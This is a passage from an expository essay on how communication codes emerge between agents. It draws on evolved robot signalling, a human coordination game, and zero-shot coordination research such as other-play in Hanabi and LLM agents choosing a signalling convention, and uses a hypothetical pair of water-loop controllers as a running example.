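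The history of this run shows how the approach acquired its effect. Around generation 20, the robots drove in straight lines. By generation 100 they had learned to avoid collisions, so two robots that met head-on got stuck, each edging forward and backing off. At generation 110, one type of robot had begun to back away after a period of close contact. Its partner, no longer blocked, resumed its straight course and so followed it. This pattern required one robot that reversed and one that didn't, and the two types coexisted until about generation 370. By then the robots had also begun to turn in circles when they sensed nothing, which made such encounters more frequent. Roughly a thousand generations later, every robot could take either role.

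The deadlock came before the response to it, and neither the driving nor the collision avoidance that caused it had evolved to inform anyone. Ritualization follows the same order. Whether the robots ended up communicating is open to dispute. Arranz, Noble and Silverman, in *The origins of communication revisited* (2011), repeated the experiment with different sensors, a different scoring rule and a set of if-then rules in place of the neural network. Many strategies evolved over 30 runs, and the most common and successful one looked much like Quinn's, so his result was probably not a quirk of one robot design.

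Arranz and colleagues didn't find a movement that became more exaggerated over time, as they would expect of a signal. They compare the robots to a driver picking up a friend. If the friend isn't outside, the driver circles the block, and the friend comes out on seeing the car go by. Each relies on the other's habits, but neither is signaling. If the driver honks three times and the friend comes out in response, the honking is a signal. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who requires a rule that relates variations in a signal to variations in the world, and they see no such rule in the robots' dance.

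To encourage signaling, Arranz and colleagues added up to 16 percent noise to the sensors and one or two bits of memory. They tested 18 combinations, with 30 runs of each. Some robots with memory exaggerated the dance, taking two steps forward and two back where others took one. But there was no general trend, and these runs didn't have the highest average scores. They conclude that the dance is a borderline case of signaling at best. The robots have little information to exchange, because each is the only thing the other can sense and the goal never changes.

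A movement can be a signal without being exaggerated, as long as it occurs because of its effect on the partner. The two experiments may therefore differ in whether they show signalling. In Quinn's run, later generations evolved more reliable ways to trigger the partner's retreat, which suggests that the movement towards the partner persisted because of this effect. In the replication, the strategy stayed essentially the same once it appeared, so there is no sign that its effect on the partner shaped it. Quinn traced only one run closely and offered it as a proof of concept.

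### Light from a crowd

The place where a group gathers can also be a cue, even if no single member's behavior is informative. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) describes experiments at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne in which groups of ten simulated robots foraged in an arena three meters wide. A food source and a poison source gave off the same red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was on the colored paper around each. Every robot could emit blue light, which the others could see.

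In one experiment, Mitri made the robots emit blue light half of the time, at random, so a single flash carried no information about food. But as the robots evolved to find food and stay near it, they crowded around it, which made that area bluer than the rest of the arena. From generation 10 onward, the robots were attracted to blue light, although nobody had designed it as a cue for food.

Mitri then let the robots' use of the light evolve too. The robots were unrelated and competed individually, and since only eight could fit around the food, a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. The information in the light peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply, and after generation 52 the robots emitted less light near the food than near the poison. They never concealed the food's location completely. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot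 that still lit up near the food lost less by doing so. After 500 generations, the robots were still slightly attracted to blue light, although being able to emit it made them perform 4.7 percent worse than groups that had no light.

Identical robots selected as groups had no such conflict. In 12 of 20 runs they evolved to light up near the food, and in all 12 they were attracted to the light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided the light, so the light had become a signal. These robots had an easier start than Quinn's, because blue light came only from other robots. The loop's pressure also changes with weather, pumps and taps. Still, the result is a reason to consider early whether the systems' interests conflict. If north runs short of hot water whenever south warms its tanks, north may learn to smooth out the pressure drops that could have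 become a code.

### The Embodied Communication Game

People can sometimes build a code when neither half of it exists, which the simulated agents on the grid could not do. Scott-Phillips and colleagues designed the Embodied Communication Game to study how. Two players, who never meet, sit at networked computers. Each controls a stick figure in a box of four squares, and in every round the computer colors each square red, blue, green or yellow at random. Both players see both boxes and both figures, but each sees the colors only in their own box. If the figures finish on squares of the same color, the pair scores a point. At least one color always appears in both boxes, so a point is always possible.

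The players can communicate only by moving their figures, which they also have to do to travel. The figures move at a fixed speed from the center of one square to the center of another, so players can't trace letters. A pair's score is its longest unbroken run of points, so playing many rounds with moderate luck gains little. Pairs played for 43 minutes and completed 193.5 rounds on average. Each player received £6, and both members of the best pair won £20.

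Most successful pairs built their codes in much the same way. They first settled on a default color, usually one that stood out to both, such as red, and went straight to it whenever they had it. If the colors in the two boxes are independent, both boxes contain red in a little under half of all rounds. A default therefore works better than guessing, but it can't produce a long run of points.

Eventually, a player with no red square did something strange, such as moving back and forth along one side of the box or circling it. Players later explained that they meant something like "No red!" or "Not plan A!". A partner who noticed chose another color despite having red. The movement was now a signal, but it only ruled out red. Three other colors remained, so the two players could still finish on different ones.

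After enough of these rounds, the players settled on the same second choice, say blue. Because the odd movement now always went with blue, it stopped meaning "no red" and came to mean "blue". Players reported that movements for the last two colors were then easy to agree on. In the finished codes, the default color therefore had no special movement, and a player signaled it by going to the square and stopping. Two of the successful pairs in this version of the game used a different kind of code, which tied each color to a number of moves or oscillations. In each of these pairs, one player invented the code alone and kept using it until the other worked it out.

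A signal for every color still isn't enough, because a player who proposes blue doesn't know whether the partner has blue. Suppose one player has red and green and the other has blue and green. The first goes to red and waits. The second has no red, so makes the movement for green. The first then goes to green and finishes, and the second joins. Scott-Phillips and colleagues call this dialogue. Successful pairs that began it earlier tended to have longer best runs (the share of rounds played before dialogue correlated with the final score at −0.75).

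To test whether the default mattered, the researchers ran the game with 12 more pairs and made one change without telling them. Whenever a pair scored on a color, at least one player didn't have that color in the next round, so two players who kept going to red could no longer score twice in a row. Any of the finished codes would still have worked perfectly, so the change affected only how pairs arrived at a code.

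| | Default color could work | Default color could not work |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that communicated | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Built up from a default | 5 | 1 |
| Invented by one player | 2 | 1 |
| Longest runs, successful pairs | 83, 66, 54, 49, 39, 17, 14 | 38, 14 |
| Longest runs, other pairs | 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 | 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 |

### Why the default helps

Many of the failed pairs had tried to communicate. The researchers looked for repetitive movements that a player made in two successive rounds, because nearly all the successful attempts had included them. They excluded four pairs who made no such movements and three who used them only to show which of their squares had the same color. In the remaining 17 of the 24 pairs, at least one player had tried to mark a movement as a signal. The partner recognized the signal in all 6 pairs that already had a default color, but in only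 3 of the 11 that did not.

Once a partner expects a default behaviour, a player can signal by departing from it. If I expect you to go straight to red and you run back and forth instead, I have a reason to ask why, but I would learn nothing from this if you had been wandering all along. In one of the six pairs, the signal was only a detour, up, left and down where a single step left would have done. Players who had not yet worked out the game made such detours constantly, but this one worked because the partner expected a direct route.

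The 6 of 6 and the 3 of 11 are weaker evidence than they look. Players chose whether to form a default, so the pairs who did may already have been better at guessing each other's thoughts. The researchers also counted a signal as recognized only if the pair built a code with it, so a partner who noticed a signal but never learned to use it would count as having missed it. The drop from seven successful pairs to two is better evidence, because the researchers took the default strategy away. But with 12 pairs in each version, the size of the effect remains uncertain.

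Scott-Phillips and his coauthors regard this as a third route to communication, available when a sender can make it apparent that they intend to communicate. It may be limited to humans, since it depends on reasoning about another's beliefs and intentions. Scott-Phillips therefore treats the game as an exception to his prediction that cues or coercion must come first. But six of the nine successful pairs had a default before they had a signal, and once a default exists, going straight to red reveals that the player has red. That move is a cue, although the players had to create it themselves. The three codes that a single player invented are clearer exceptions.

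### Deviations on a busy pipe

South's nearest equivalent to a default color is its forecast of the pressure, based on the hour, the weather and the speed of its pump. A dip stands out if it is large compared with the forecast's usual error. Suppose the forecast is typically off by 0.2 kilopascals at half past five, when the buildings' occupants are asleep, and by 2 kilopascals at half past six. A dip of 1 kilopascal is five times the usual error at the earlier time but half the usual error at the later one, so South could detect the valve movement that caused it only at the earlier time.

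How much a dip should sway south also depends on how often ordinary control produces one. By Bayes' rule,

odds that north means the dips = prior odds × P(dips | north means them) / P(dips | ordinary control).

Let south begin with odds of 1 to 1,000 that north is signaling at all, and suppose that a signaling north would dip the pressure on half of all mornings. If ordinary control produces such a dip on one morning in 200, each one multiplies the odds by 100. After dips on two mornings in a row, the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of a signal. If ordinary control produces the dip on one morning in four, each one only doubles the odds, and south would need ten in a row to reach even odds. (This treats the mornings as independent, which real ones rarely are.)

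Ordinary control also changes over time. North responds to cold fronts, holidays and repairs, and after a software update it may behave differently every day for weeks. If south can't update its expectations fast enough, it is like a player whose partner has no default. The problem could be worse if the two controllers keep adapting to each other, because each would change the behavior the other uses as its baseline.

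Even a dip that clearly departs from the forecast may have nothing to do with south. A sticking valve can produce a one-minute dip at the same time every morning, and a well-designed controller would report it as a fault. In the Embodied Communication Game, a figure moves only when a player presses a key, and both players are trying to win the same point. Because they share a goal and have no other way to communicate, an odd movement by one is probably meant for the other. South has no comparable reason to treat a dip as a message unless its makers have built one in or it has learned from experience that north's oddities are worth attending to. A dip that follows north's forecasts, and stops when south no longer responds to it, would be harder to attribute to a valve.

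If south does get that far, the stages of the game carry over. If south waits by default because most mornings are light, a dip means "not the usual". With two possible forecasts, that must mean heavy demand. With three, it could mean heavy or moderate demand, just as "no red" left three colors open. The controllers would then be in partial pooling, where urn learners sometimes get stuck. The players in the game got past this point because they saw all the colors at the end of every round, and so knew which color their partner had chosen.

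### Learning without being told whether it worked

North can't see south's tanks, so it gets no such information. Blythe and Fisch (2025), in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, argue that most accounts of how codes arise overlook this difficulty. They assume that somebody indicates, perhaps by pointing, whether the receiver understood correctly. But anyone who can indicate the intended meaning can already communicate it, which makes the new signal redundant. Blythe and Fisch's model therefore has no feedback about success. A meeting between two agents goes as follows:

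1. The context makes some topics more likely than others. The sender assigns topic m the probability ρ_s(m), the receiver assigns it ρ_r(m), and the sender draws a topic from its own probabilities.
2. The sender chooses signal s with probability φ_s(s|m), which reflects how often it remembers others using s for m.
3. The receiver picks an interpretation with a probability proportional to ρ_r(m) φ_r(s|m), its own expectation of the topic multiplied by its own record of how others use the signal.
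4. The receiver stores the signal under that interpretation, as if it were certainly correct, and its older memories fade by a fraction λ.

On the loop, the context might be a weather report. If it forecasts snow, both controllers can predict heavy demand before either adjusts a valve.

Storing your own guesses as facts seems a poor way to learn, and in a population of identical agents it would indeed lead nowhere. Blythe and Fisch show that a code emerges from a state without one in a large, well-connected population if

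λα < C(1 − V)(A − (1 − V)/(1 + V)).

Here α is the weight of a permanent expectation that any signal might be used for any meaning. The other three quantities run from 0 to 1 in the cases that matter here. C measures how far the context narrows down the topic, A how well the sender's and receiver's expectations agree, and V how much agents differ in their use of signals. If V is 0, the right side can't be positive, so no code forms. If V is 0.25, a code can form only if A exceeds 0.6, and if V is 0.5, only if A exceeds one third. The differences that V measures come from chance in which agents hear which signals, so nobody sets V by hand.

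To see how differences help, take perfect agreement about the context (A = 1), two signals, and two agents who use "drop" for heavy demand with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. Each is pulled toward their average of 0.7, but the pull is proportional to φ(1 − φ), where φ is the agent's own probability. That is 0.16 for the first agent and 0.24 for the second. The one who uses the majority signal less therefore moves up faster than the other moves down, and the average rises. In general, if the two agents each differ from the average φ by ε, the average changes at a rate proportional to

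ε²(2φ − 1).

This is positive when φ is above one half and negative when it is below, so whichever signal is ahead by chance moves further ahead. If ε is 0, nothing happens.

Learning with feedback can start from nothing only if the number of meanings is below 1/(λα), which is 2,000 for λ = 0.01 and α = 0.05. With more meanings, the first guesses fail so often that no chance association lasts long enough to spread. The model without feedback has no such limit. However, if the context always makes the topic clear to both agents in advance, they don't need the signals, and some signals can fall out of use.

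North and south could satisfy part of the condition, since they share the weather and the calendar. Other parts are harder to meet. The agents learn to send by receiving, so both controllers would have to take both roles and use the same signals for the same meanings. The condition also applies to large populations. Blythe and Fisch found that small groups can reach a code through random fluctuations even when the condition fails, but two controllers would then be depending on luck.

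Like transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, the model learns to predict which signal comes next in a given context. Blythe and Fisch suggest that groups of transformers with related views of the same subject matter might develop a common way of classifying it without any reward, but they did not test this. Their agents know from the start which signals exist and treat each one as a message about some topic, so the ability to recognise a signal is built into the model.

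## Why equally good codes are hard to choose between

Suppose south has worked out that north's early pressure changes are messages about demand. It still doesn't know whether a drop means heavy or light demand, and comparing the two codes doesn't help, because they are equally good.

### Codes picked at random

If north and south each pick one of the n! one-to-one codes independently at random, south is equally likely to read any signal as each of the n states. South therefore reads the signal correctly with probability 1/n in every state. The two codes match completely with probability 1/n!.

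With three states, south's code can relate to north's in six equally likely ways. In one of them the codes agree on all three states, in three they agree on one state, and in two they agree on none. They can't agree on exactly two, because only one signal would then be left for the third state. The average success rate is (1 + 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 0)/6 = 1/3.

| States | Possible codes | Average success | Chance of a complete match | Chance of agreeing on no state |
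|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 24 | 25% | 4.2% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 12.5% | 0.0025% | 36.8% |

If the states are equally likely, south would also be right 1/n of the time by guessing without a gauge, so two perfect codes picked separately give no advantage on average. When one state is more common, using them is worse than ignoring the gauge. If nine mornings in ten are light, random codes still succeed only half the time, while a south that always waits succeeds 90 percent of the time.

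### Symmetry

What makes the codes equally good is a symmetry, meaning a relabeling of the states, actions or signals that leaves the problem and its payoffs unchanged. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, a one-to-one relabeling φ is a symmetry if

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

R(φ(s), φ(a), φ(s′)) = R(s, a, s′),

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a).

Here a stands for the actions of all parties, s and s′ for the states before and after those actions, and o for what a party observes. P gives the probability of the next state, R the payoff, and O the probability of the observation. Their example is a robot that has to reach the middle of a room. If we mirror the room from left to right and swap the commands "left" and "right", the robot faces the same task.

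Swapping "drop" and "rise" for both controllers on the loop turns one signaling system into the other. If both changes take the same energy and show up equally well on the gauge, every pair of strategies has the same payoff as its swapped version. A learner that knows only the structure of the problem then has no grounds for choosing between the two systems.

Agents that train together can still end up with a code, because chance breaks the symmetry for both at once. The urn learners' first success happened to favor "drop for light", and both adjusted to it. But suppose a second pair of urn learners trains on a loop in another town, and the two pairs then exchange receivers. Each sender's code matches its new receiver's with probability 1/2, and otherwise they get every morning wrong. Self-play tests agents with the partners they trained with, and cross-play tests them with partners that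 trained independently. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the agents depend on arbitrary choices made during training.

### Nine levers and an odd one

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game for two strangers. Each chooses one of ten levers, and they earn something only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The players have no common names for the levers, so neither can distinguish the nine in a way that the other would share. If both go for a lever that pays 1, they can only pick at random among nine, and they earn on average

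9 × (1/9 × 1/9) × 1 = 1/9 ≈ 0.11.

There is only one odd lever, so if both choose it, their choices match and they earn 0.9. It would be the better choice at any payoff above 1/9.

Ordinary self-play never finds this solution, because a learner that controls both players in training can have them both pull, say, the fourth lever and earn 1. In the experiment, self-play agents earned 1 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs.

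Hu and colleagues' learning rule, other-play, trains each agent as if its partner might have relabeled the problem. With J for the expected payoff, π¹ and π² for the two players' strategies, and φ drawn at random from the known symmetries, it looks for the pair π that maximizes

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ].

A plan to pull the fourth lever scores only 1/9 by this measure, because the relabeled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. A plan to pull the odd lever scores 0.9, because no symmetry maps that lever to another. During training, each player sees a differently relabeled version of the game in every episode. Other-play agents chose the odd lever and earned 0.9 with both their own partners and strangers.

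This is the right choice only if the partner reasons the same way. Against an agent from ordinary self-play, choosing the odd lever earns nothing, while choosing any of the other nine earns 1/9 on average. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend other-play as a rule for all designers to adopt, not as the best reply to whatever agents exist.

On the loop, other-play rules out both codes that use a drop and a rise. If the learner uses either one, its relabeled partner uses the same code half the time and the opposite code the other half, so the success rate is 50 percent. The learner does at least as well by ignoring the gauge and always choosing the act for the more common forecast. Because other-play prevents the controllers from relying on an arbitrary code, they end up without a code when every available one is arbitrary.

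### Other-play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. A player can use up a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one color or one rank. The players work together to build a stack of cards in order for each of five colors, for a maximum score of 25. The colors are interchangeable, so they can be relabeled in 5! = 120 ways without changing the game.

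The researchers started from the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong self-play method at the time. They also tried adding a training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or not certain to be either. For each version, they trained 12 agents that differed in network design and random seed.

| Training method | Average self-play score | Average cross-play score |
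|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With the extra task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first row shows how badly a code can fail outside the pair that formed it. One agent used a hint about the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", while its cross-play partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points with almost no loss in self-play. The extra task alone raised the cross-play score slightly more, though it makes no use of symmetry. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged agents to act on what they could infer about their cards.

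In a small test, 20 members of a board-game club each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. None of them had learned other-play, so avoiding arbitrary conventions seems to help even with partners who haven't learned to avoid them. This was a preliminary result from 2020, and other methods have since achieved higher cross-play scores than those in the table.

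### When other-play has several answers

Relabeling the colors did not eliminate all private codes. One of the other-play agents used a hint about *any* color to mean "play your fifth card". This code treats all colors alike, so relabeling them does not change it, but a partner that does not use the same code will misread the hint.

Treutlein and colleagues showed that this weakness comes from the method itself. They define a label-free coordination game, in which each designer trains agents on a version of the same problem with its states, actions and observations renumbered at random. The agents are then translated back to the original numbering and paired with agents from other designers. The goal is to choose one learning rule for all the designers to use.

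Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain a point if they choose the same lever and lose one if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. They can only choose at random in the first round, and again in the second if they mismatched. If they matched, they can guarantee a point in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan averages 0.5 points over the two rounds when both players follow it, which is the best possible. If one repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5, because they always choose different levers in the second round after matching in the first. If each designer's training is equally likely to produce either plan, the average in cross-play is 0, the same as choosing at random in both rounds.

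Renumbering the levers does not help, because a player who repeats still repeats under the new numbers. Other-play training therefore never pairs a player following one plan with a player following the other. When Hu and colleagues used other-play alone in Hanabi, a gap of more than 8 points remained between self-play and cross-play scores. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this failure to pair different plans, rather than poor optimization, may explain the gap.

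The loop has a similar case. Let north also have the option of leaving the pressure alone, and let 60 percent of mornings be light. A drop and a rise are still interchangeable, but stillness is different from both. North can keep still before light demand and change the pressure in either direction before heavy demand, while south warms its tanks after any change. This code survives every relabeling and always succeeds. But so does the code in which stillness means heavy demand, and a north with one code and a south with the other are wrong every morning. (If moving the valve takes energy, the first code earns slightly more and the tie disappears.)

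To break such ties, Treutlein and colleagues had each designer train up to 32 solutions and keep the one that a shared scoring function rated highest. The function was an untrained neural network with the same random weights for every designer. Cross-play scores came close to the optimum. Their own stricter test would rule this method out because the designers share a random seed. A preference for simple plans would be less arbitrary, and it would favor repeating over switching.

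Sometimes none of other-play's solutions is sensible. In another lever game from Treutlein and colleagues, the two players have slightly different tasks in the last round. The best other-play solution uses this difference to decide which player switches levers after a mismatch. That avoids a second mismatch, but the difference has nothing to do with who should switch, and a designer could just as well have chosen the other player. The researchers would prefer both players to pick at random again, but no tie-breaker can select that plan because it scores lower than the best solutions under other-play.

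### Letting history supply the labels

Parties that meet repeatedly can use their shared history to tell the options apart. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analyzed players with identical preferences who face the same coordination problem many times. In some of their examples, the players use a precedent as a focal point, an option that stands out to both and that each expects the other to choose. Players may even choose an inferior option early on, hoping to create a useful precedent.

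Two players can coordinate on one of two options even if they have no common names for them. Both choose at random until they match, and then stay with the options that matched. They match in each round with probability 1/2, so the chance that they are still uncoordinated after t rounds is (1/2)^t, or about 3 percent after five rounds. On average they fail once before the first match. Neither player needs to know what the other calls the option, because each can identify it as the one they both chose last time.

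Two players trying to choose the same option can do so more easily with three options than with two. If they choose differently in the first round, both then take the option that neither has used. They are certain to match by the second round and, if their first choices are random, they fail an average of 2/3 of a time. With only two options, a mismatch uses both, so neither stands out as the one to choose next.

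The two-option method also works for the loop. North and south each pick a code at random on the first morning. If south's act is right, their codes match, and that single success establishes the meaning of both the drop and the rise. If it is wrong, they must be using opposite codes, and exactly one of them should switch. Each can toss a coin to decide whether to switch, which gives them an even chance of matching the next morning. They would be wrong about once on average, whereas the urn learners still had a success rate of 62.5 percent after six rounds. However, both controllers have to learn each morning whether south was right, and they have to know that they are playing this game. They would do even better with a rule that only the sender switches after a failure, or that only the receiver does, but choosing between those two rules raises the original problem again.

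Goyal and Janssen (1996) argue in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* that precedent alone is not enough for players to coordinate. Suppose the players have two options and have just chosen the same one. They could all stay with it or all alternate between the two options in step, and both plans would be equally good. If one player stays and another alternates, their choices will not match in the next round. The players therefore need a convention about how to continue before they can use the match to form a convention about the options. In Goyal and Janssen's analysis, this difficulty does not arise with three options, or with five if the players care little enough about future rounds, because the best plan is then unique. It remains with two, four, or six or more options.

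They argue more broadly that any finite history fits many rules. Even the rule "do the same again" depends on how a player describes what it did. North might record its signal as opening the valve for one minute, while south records it as a pressure drop of 1 kilopascal. The two descriptions agree until a third building joins the loop and the same valve movement produces a smaller drop. If north then opens the valve for one minute, it has repeated the signal by its own record but not by south's.

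Learning by Bayes' rule does not solve this problem either. If south starts out certain that north will switch codes some morning, it may keep expecting the switch the next morning, no matter how long north has used the same code. Goyal and Janssen conclude that rational learners need some shared background before they can develop a new convention.

I take this as a limit on what rationality can guarantee, not as evidence that precedent rarely works. Most people would probably repeat a successful choice. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found that people did not always use the optimal strategy, even when there was only one. They learned in the optimal way when the task was simple and gave them little information, but irrelevant information and greater complexity hindered them.

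### Symmetries that the designer does not supply

Other-play needs a list of symmetries, which is easy to write for the colors in Hanabi but hard for a complicated physical system. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) let agents discover the relabelings themselves and widened the definition of a symmetry. A relabeling counts as an expected return symmetry if it turns the best self-play strategies into equally good ones, even if it changes how the game proceeds. In one of their examples, two ways of matching lead through different states and give rewards at different times, but the total reward is the same. Swapping them is not a symmetry in the strict sense, yet two independent learners could easily settle on different ways of matching.

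To find such relabelings, an agent first trains several self-play strategies with different random seeds. It then holds them fixed and searches for relabelings that preserve their scores. The strategies must keep some randomness, favoring better actions without always choosing them, so that the search also covers situations that perfect play would never reach.

In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues compared groups of five agents, all using the same standard learning algorithm. Plain self-play agents scored 4.02 in cross-play. Other-play raised this to 8.61 with all 120 color relabelings, and to 21.64 with 11 relabelings that each agent had discovered itself. Self-play scores stayed near 24 throughout. The agents that discovered these wider symmetries had less information about the game but coordinated much better, which suggests that most of the incompatible conventions in these runs did not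 come from the colors.

The results in Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen where agents cook together, are less encouraging. Average cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap narrowed mainly because agents did far worse with the partners they had trained with. The method also fails in the two-lever game, since no relabeling of actions and observations turns repeating into switching. With three levers, it recovers all six permutations, and after a mismatch the agents can choose the lever that neither has used, as in Haller and Crawford's analysis.

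Another method needs no list of symmetries. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) give agents a bonus for acting unpredictably during training. They prove, for an idealized version of the learning process, that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same strategy, which treats symmetric options alike. After training, each agent always takes its most probable action.

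The smallest example has three options. Two players earn 2 if they both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if they choose one each, and 1 if either of them chooses the third. Agents trained by self-play settle on the first or the second option, so agents from separate runs average 0 when paired. Once the weight of the bonus passes a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, all runs settle on the third. In Hanabi, a fairly ordinary algorithm with an unusually large bonus beat earlier specialized methods when agents trained from different seeds played together. But in a newer cooperative game called Yokai, a bonus large enough to make all runs converge produced very poor play. On a loop where the only signals are a drop and a rise, a strategy that treats them alike would use both equally often for every forecast, and south would learn nothing from the gauge.

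### Shared code as an unnoticed agreement

Most of these cross-play scores come from agents that one research team trained with the same program, changing only the random seed. If a quirk of that program makes all the agents favor the same convention, they will appear to coordinate without an agreement, even though the shared program took the place of one.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested for this with other-play in Yokai. They built 22 versions of the learning program, with differences such as the type of neural network, its starting weights, the number of layers and the schedule for slowing down learning. They trained eight agents with each version and discarded the 11 versions whose agents averaged below 5 in self-play. Among the remaining 11, agents averaged 4.89 (95 percent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) with partners from other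 training runs of the same version and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) with partners from different versions. A small difference is possible, but there is no sign of a large one.

This is good evidence that the details they varied were not a hidden agreement. If agents had been relying on, say, the same starting weights, they should have done worse with partners whose program used different ones. The test is weaker evidence about two companies that write their software from scratch, because all 22 versions came from one team and combined other-play with the same underlying algorithm, so they shared one interpretation of the method. Wolski and colleagues also tested only one game. The agents could still have relied on something all the versions shared, such as how the game presents observations to them.

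Language models from different companies are a more demanding test because they differ in much more than a few settings. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents based on language models had to choose the same target. Their predictions of each other's choices agreed when one target clearly stood out. When several stood out equally, each agent broke the tie by its own random sampling, and they chose different targets.

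*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents a game that closely resembles the choice on the loop. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or off, or spend 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. She and Bob can also quit for a small reward. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, using it earns 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

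The prompts told the models to aim for high scores with unfamiliar partners, but most did poorly. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then decided that "on" would usually mean cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that the natural convention was for "on" to mean dog. Greater ability does not reliably help. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose to remove the wall. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

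Hayler and colleagues then gave both agents the same short statement of general principles for coordinating with strangers. With it, the agents consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. Like other-play, the statement is an agreement about method, made before the agents know which game they will play. It kept them from trusting an arbitrary code, but they still had no code for the light, and doing without one meant giving up half of the possible reward.

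## Codes suggested by cost, frequency and salience

Alice and Bob could not settle on a meaning for their light because neither code had an advantage over the other. Suppose instead that Alice lost a point each time she switched the light on, and that three animals in four were dogs. She would then lose a quarter of a point per round on average if she left the light off for dogs and switched it on for cats, and three quarters of a point if she did the reverse. If both players knew this, and each expected the other to act on it, they could choose the same code without having met.

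### Focal points

The American economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. He told Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communication. LaCroix (2020) reports in *Complex Signals* that more than half chose Grand Central Station and almost everyone chose noon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such an option a focal point.

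An option that stands out is focal only if each party expects the other to choose it. Someone who always meets friends at a certain café would be foolish to wait there for a stranger. In principle, each party must also expect the other to expect this, and so on, but the experiments that LaCroix cites suggest that most people stop within three steps of this reasoning. A focal point doesn't have to be the best option, since two people who both go to a noisy station still meet.

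Grand Central stands out because of what people know about New York. A machine that stored the city as a list of numbered locations would have no reason to prefer it. In Hu and colleagues' game, one lever has a payoff of 0.9 and the other nine have a payoff of 1. The odd lever stands out because of the structure of the problem, since it is the only one with its payoff however the players number the levers. The language models in the previous section were relying on culture and labels, as people do with Grand Central, when they guessed that "on" would naturally mean cat, or dog.

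North and south may have different makers and share no names, so they can more easily use the second kind. The cost of a pressure change and the frequency of a forecast are both structural, since renaming a signal doesn't change its cost.

### Why one code can be cheapest

Suppose that north forecasts light demand with probability 0.6, moderate demand with probability 0.3 and heavy demand with probability 0.1. It can send a short pulse for 1 unit of energy, a drop in pressure for 2 or a rise for 3. If p_i is the probability of forecast i and c_i is the cost of the change that stands for it, a code costs

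C = Σ_i p_i c_i

on average. All six one-to-one codes transmit the forecast perfectly, but they differ in cost.

| Light (0.6) | Moderate (0.3) | Heavy (0.1) | Average cost | Average cost if the forecasts were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pulse (1) | drop (2) | rise (3) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| pulse (1) | rise (3) | drop (2) | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| drop (2) | pulse (1) | rise (3) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| drop (2) | rise (3) | pulse (1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
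| rise (3) | pulse (1) | drop (2) | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| rise (3) | drop (2) | pulse (1) | 2.5 | 2.0 |

To see why the cheapest change belongs to the commonest forecast, take any two forecasts i and j and swap their signals. The swap lowers the average cost by

(p_i − p_j)(c_i − c_j).

This saving is positive whenever the more common forecast has the costlier signal, so only the code in the first row can't be improved by swapping two signals. The saving is zero if the two forecasts are equally likely or the two signals cost the same, so neither unequal costs nor unequal frequencies are enough on their own to single out a code. The product also shows which parts of the code are weakly determined. Swapping the signals for moderate and heavy demand in the best code adds only 0.2 units, because both forecasts are fairly rare.

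A pair that learns together can still end up with the code in the last row. Suppose a right response is worth b units. On a light morning, north could save 2 units by sending a pulse instead of a rise, but south would take the pulse to mean heavy demand, and the pair would lose b. If b is more than 2, neither controller gains by changing alone, so the most expensive code is an equilibrium. Because this workable alternative exists, the best code still counts as a convention by Lewis's definition. Cost gives two strangers a reason to aim for the first row, but it doesn't make a pair that has already settled on another code switch.

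### Robot arms that signal by moving

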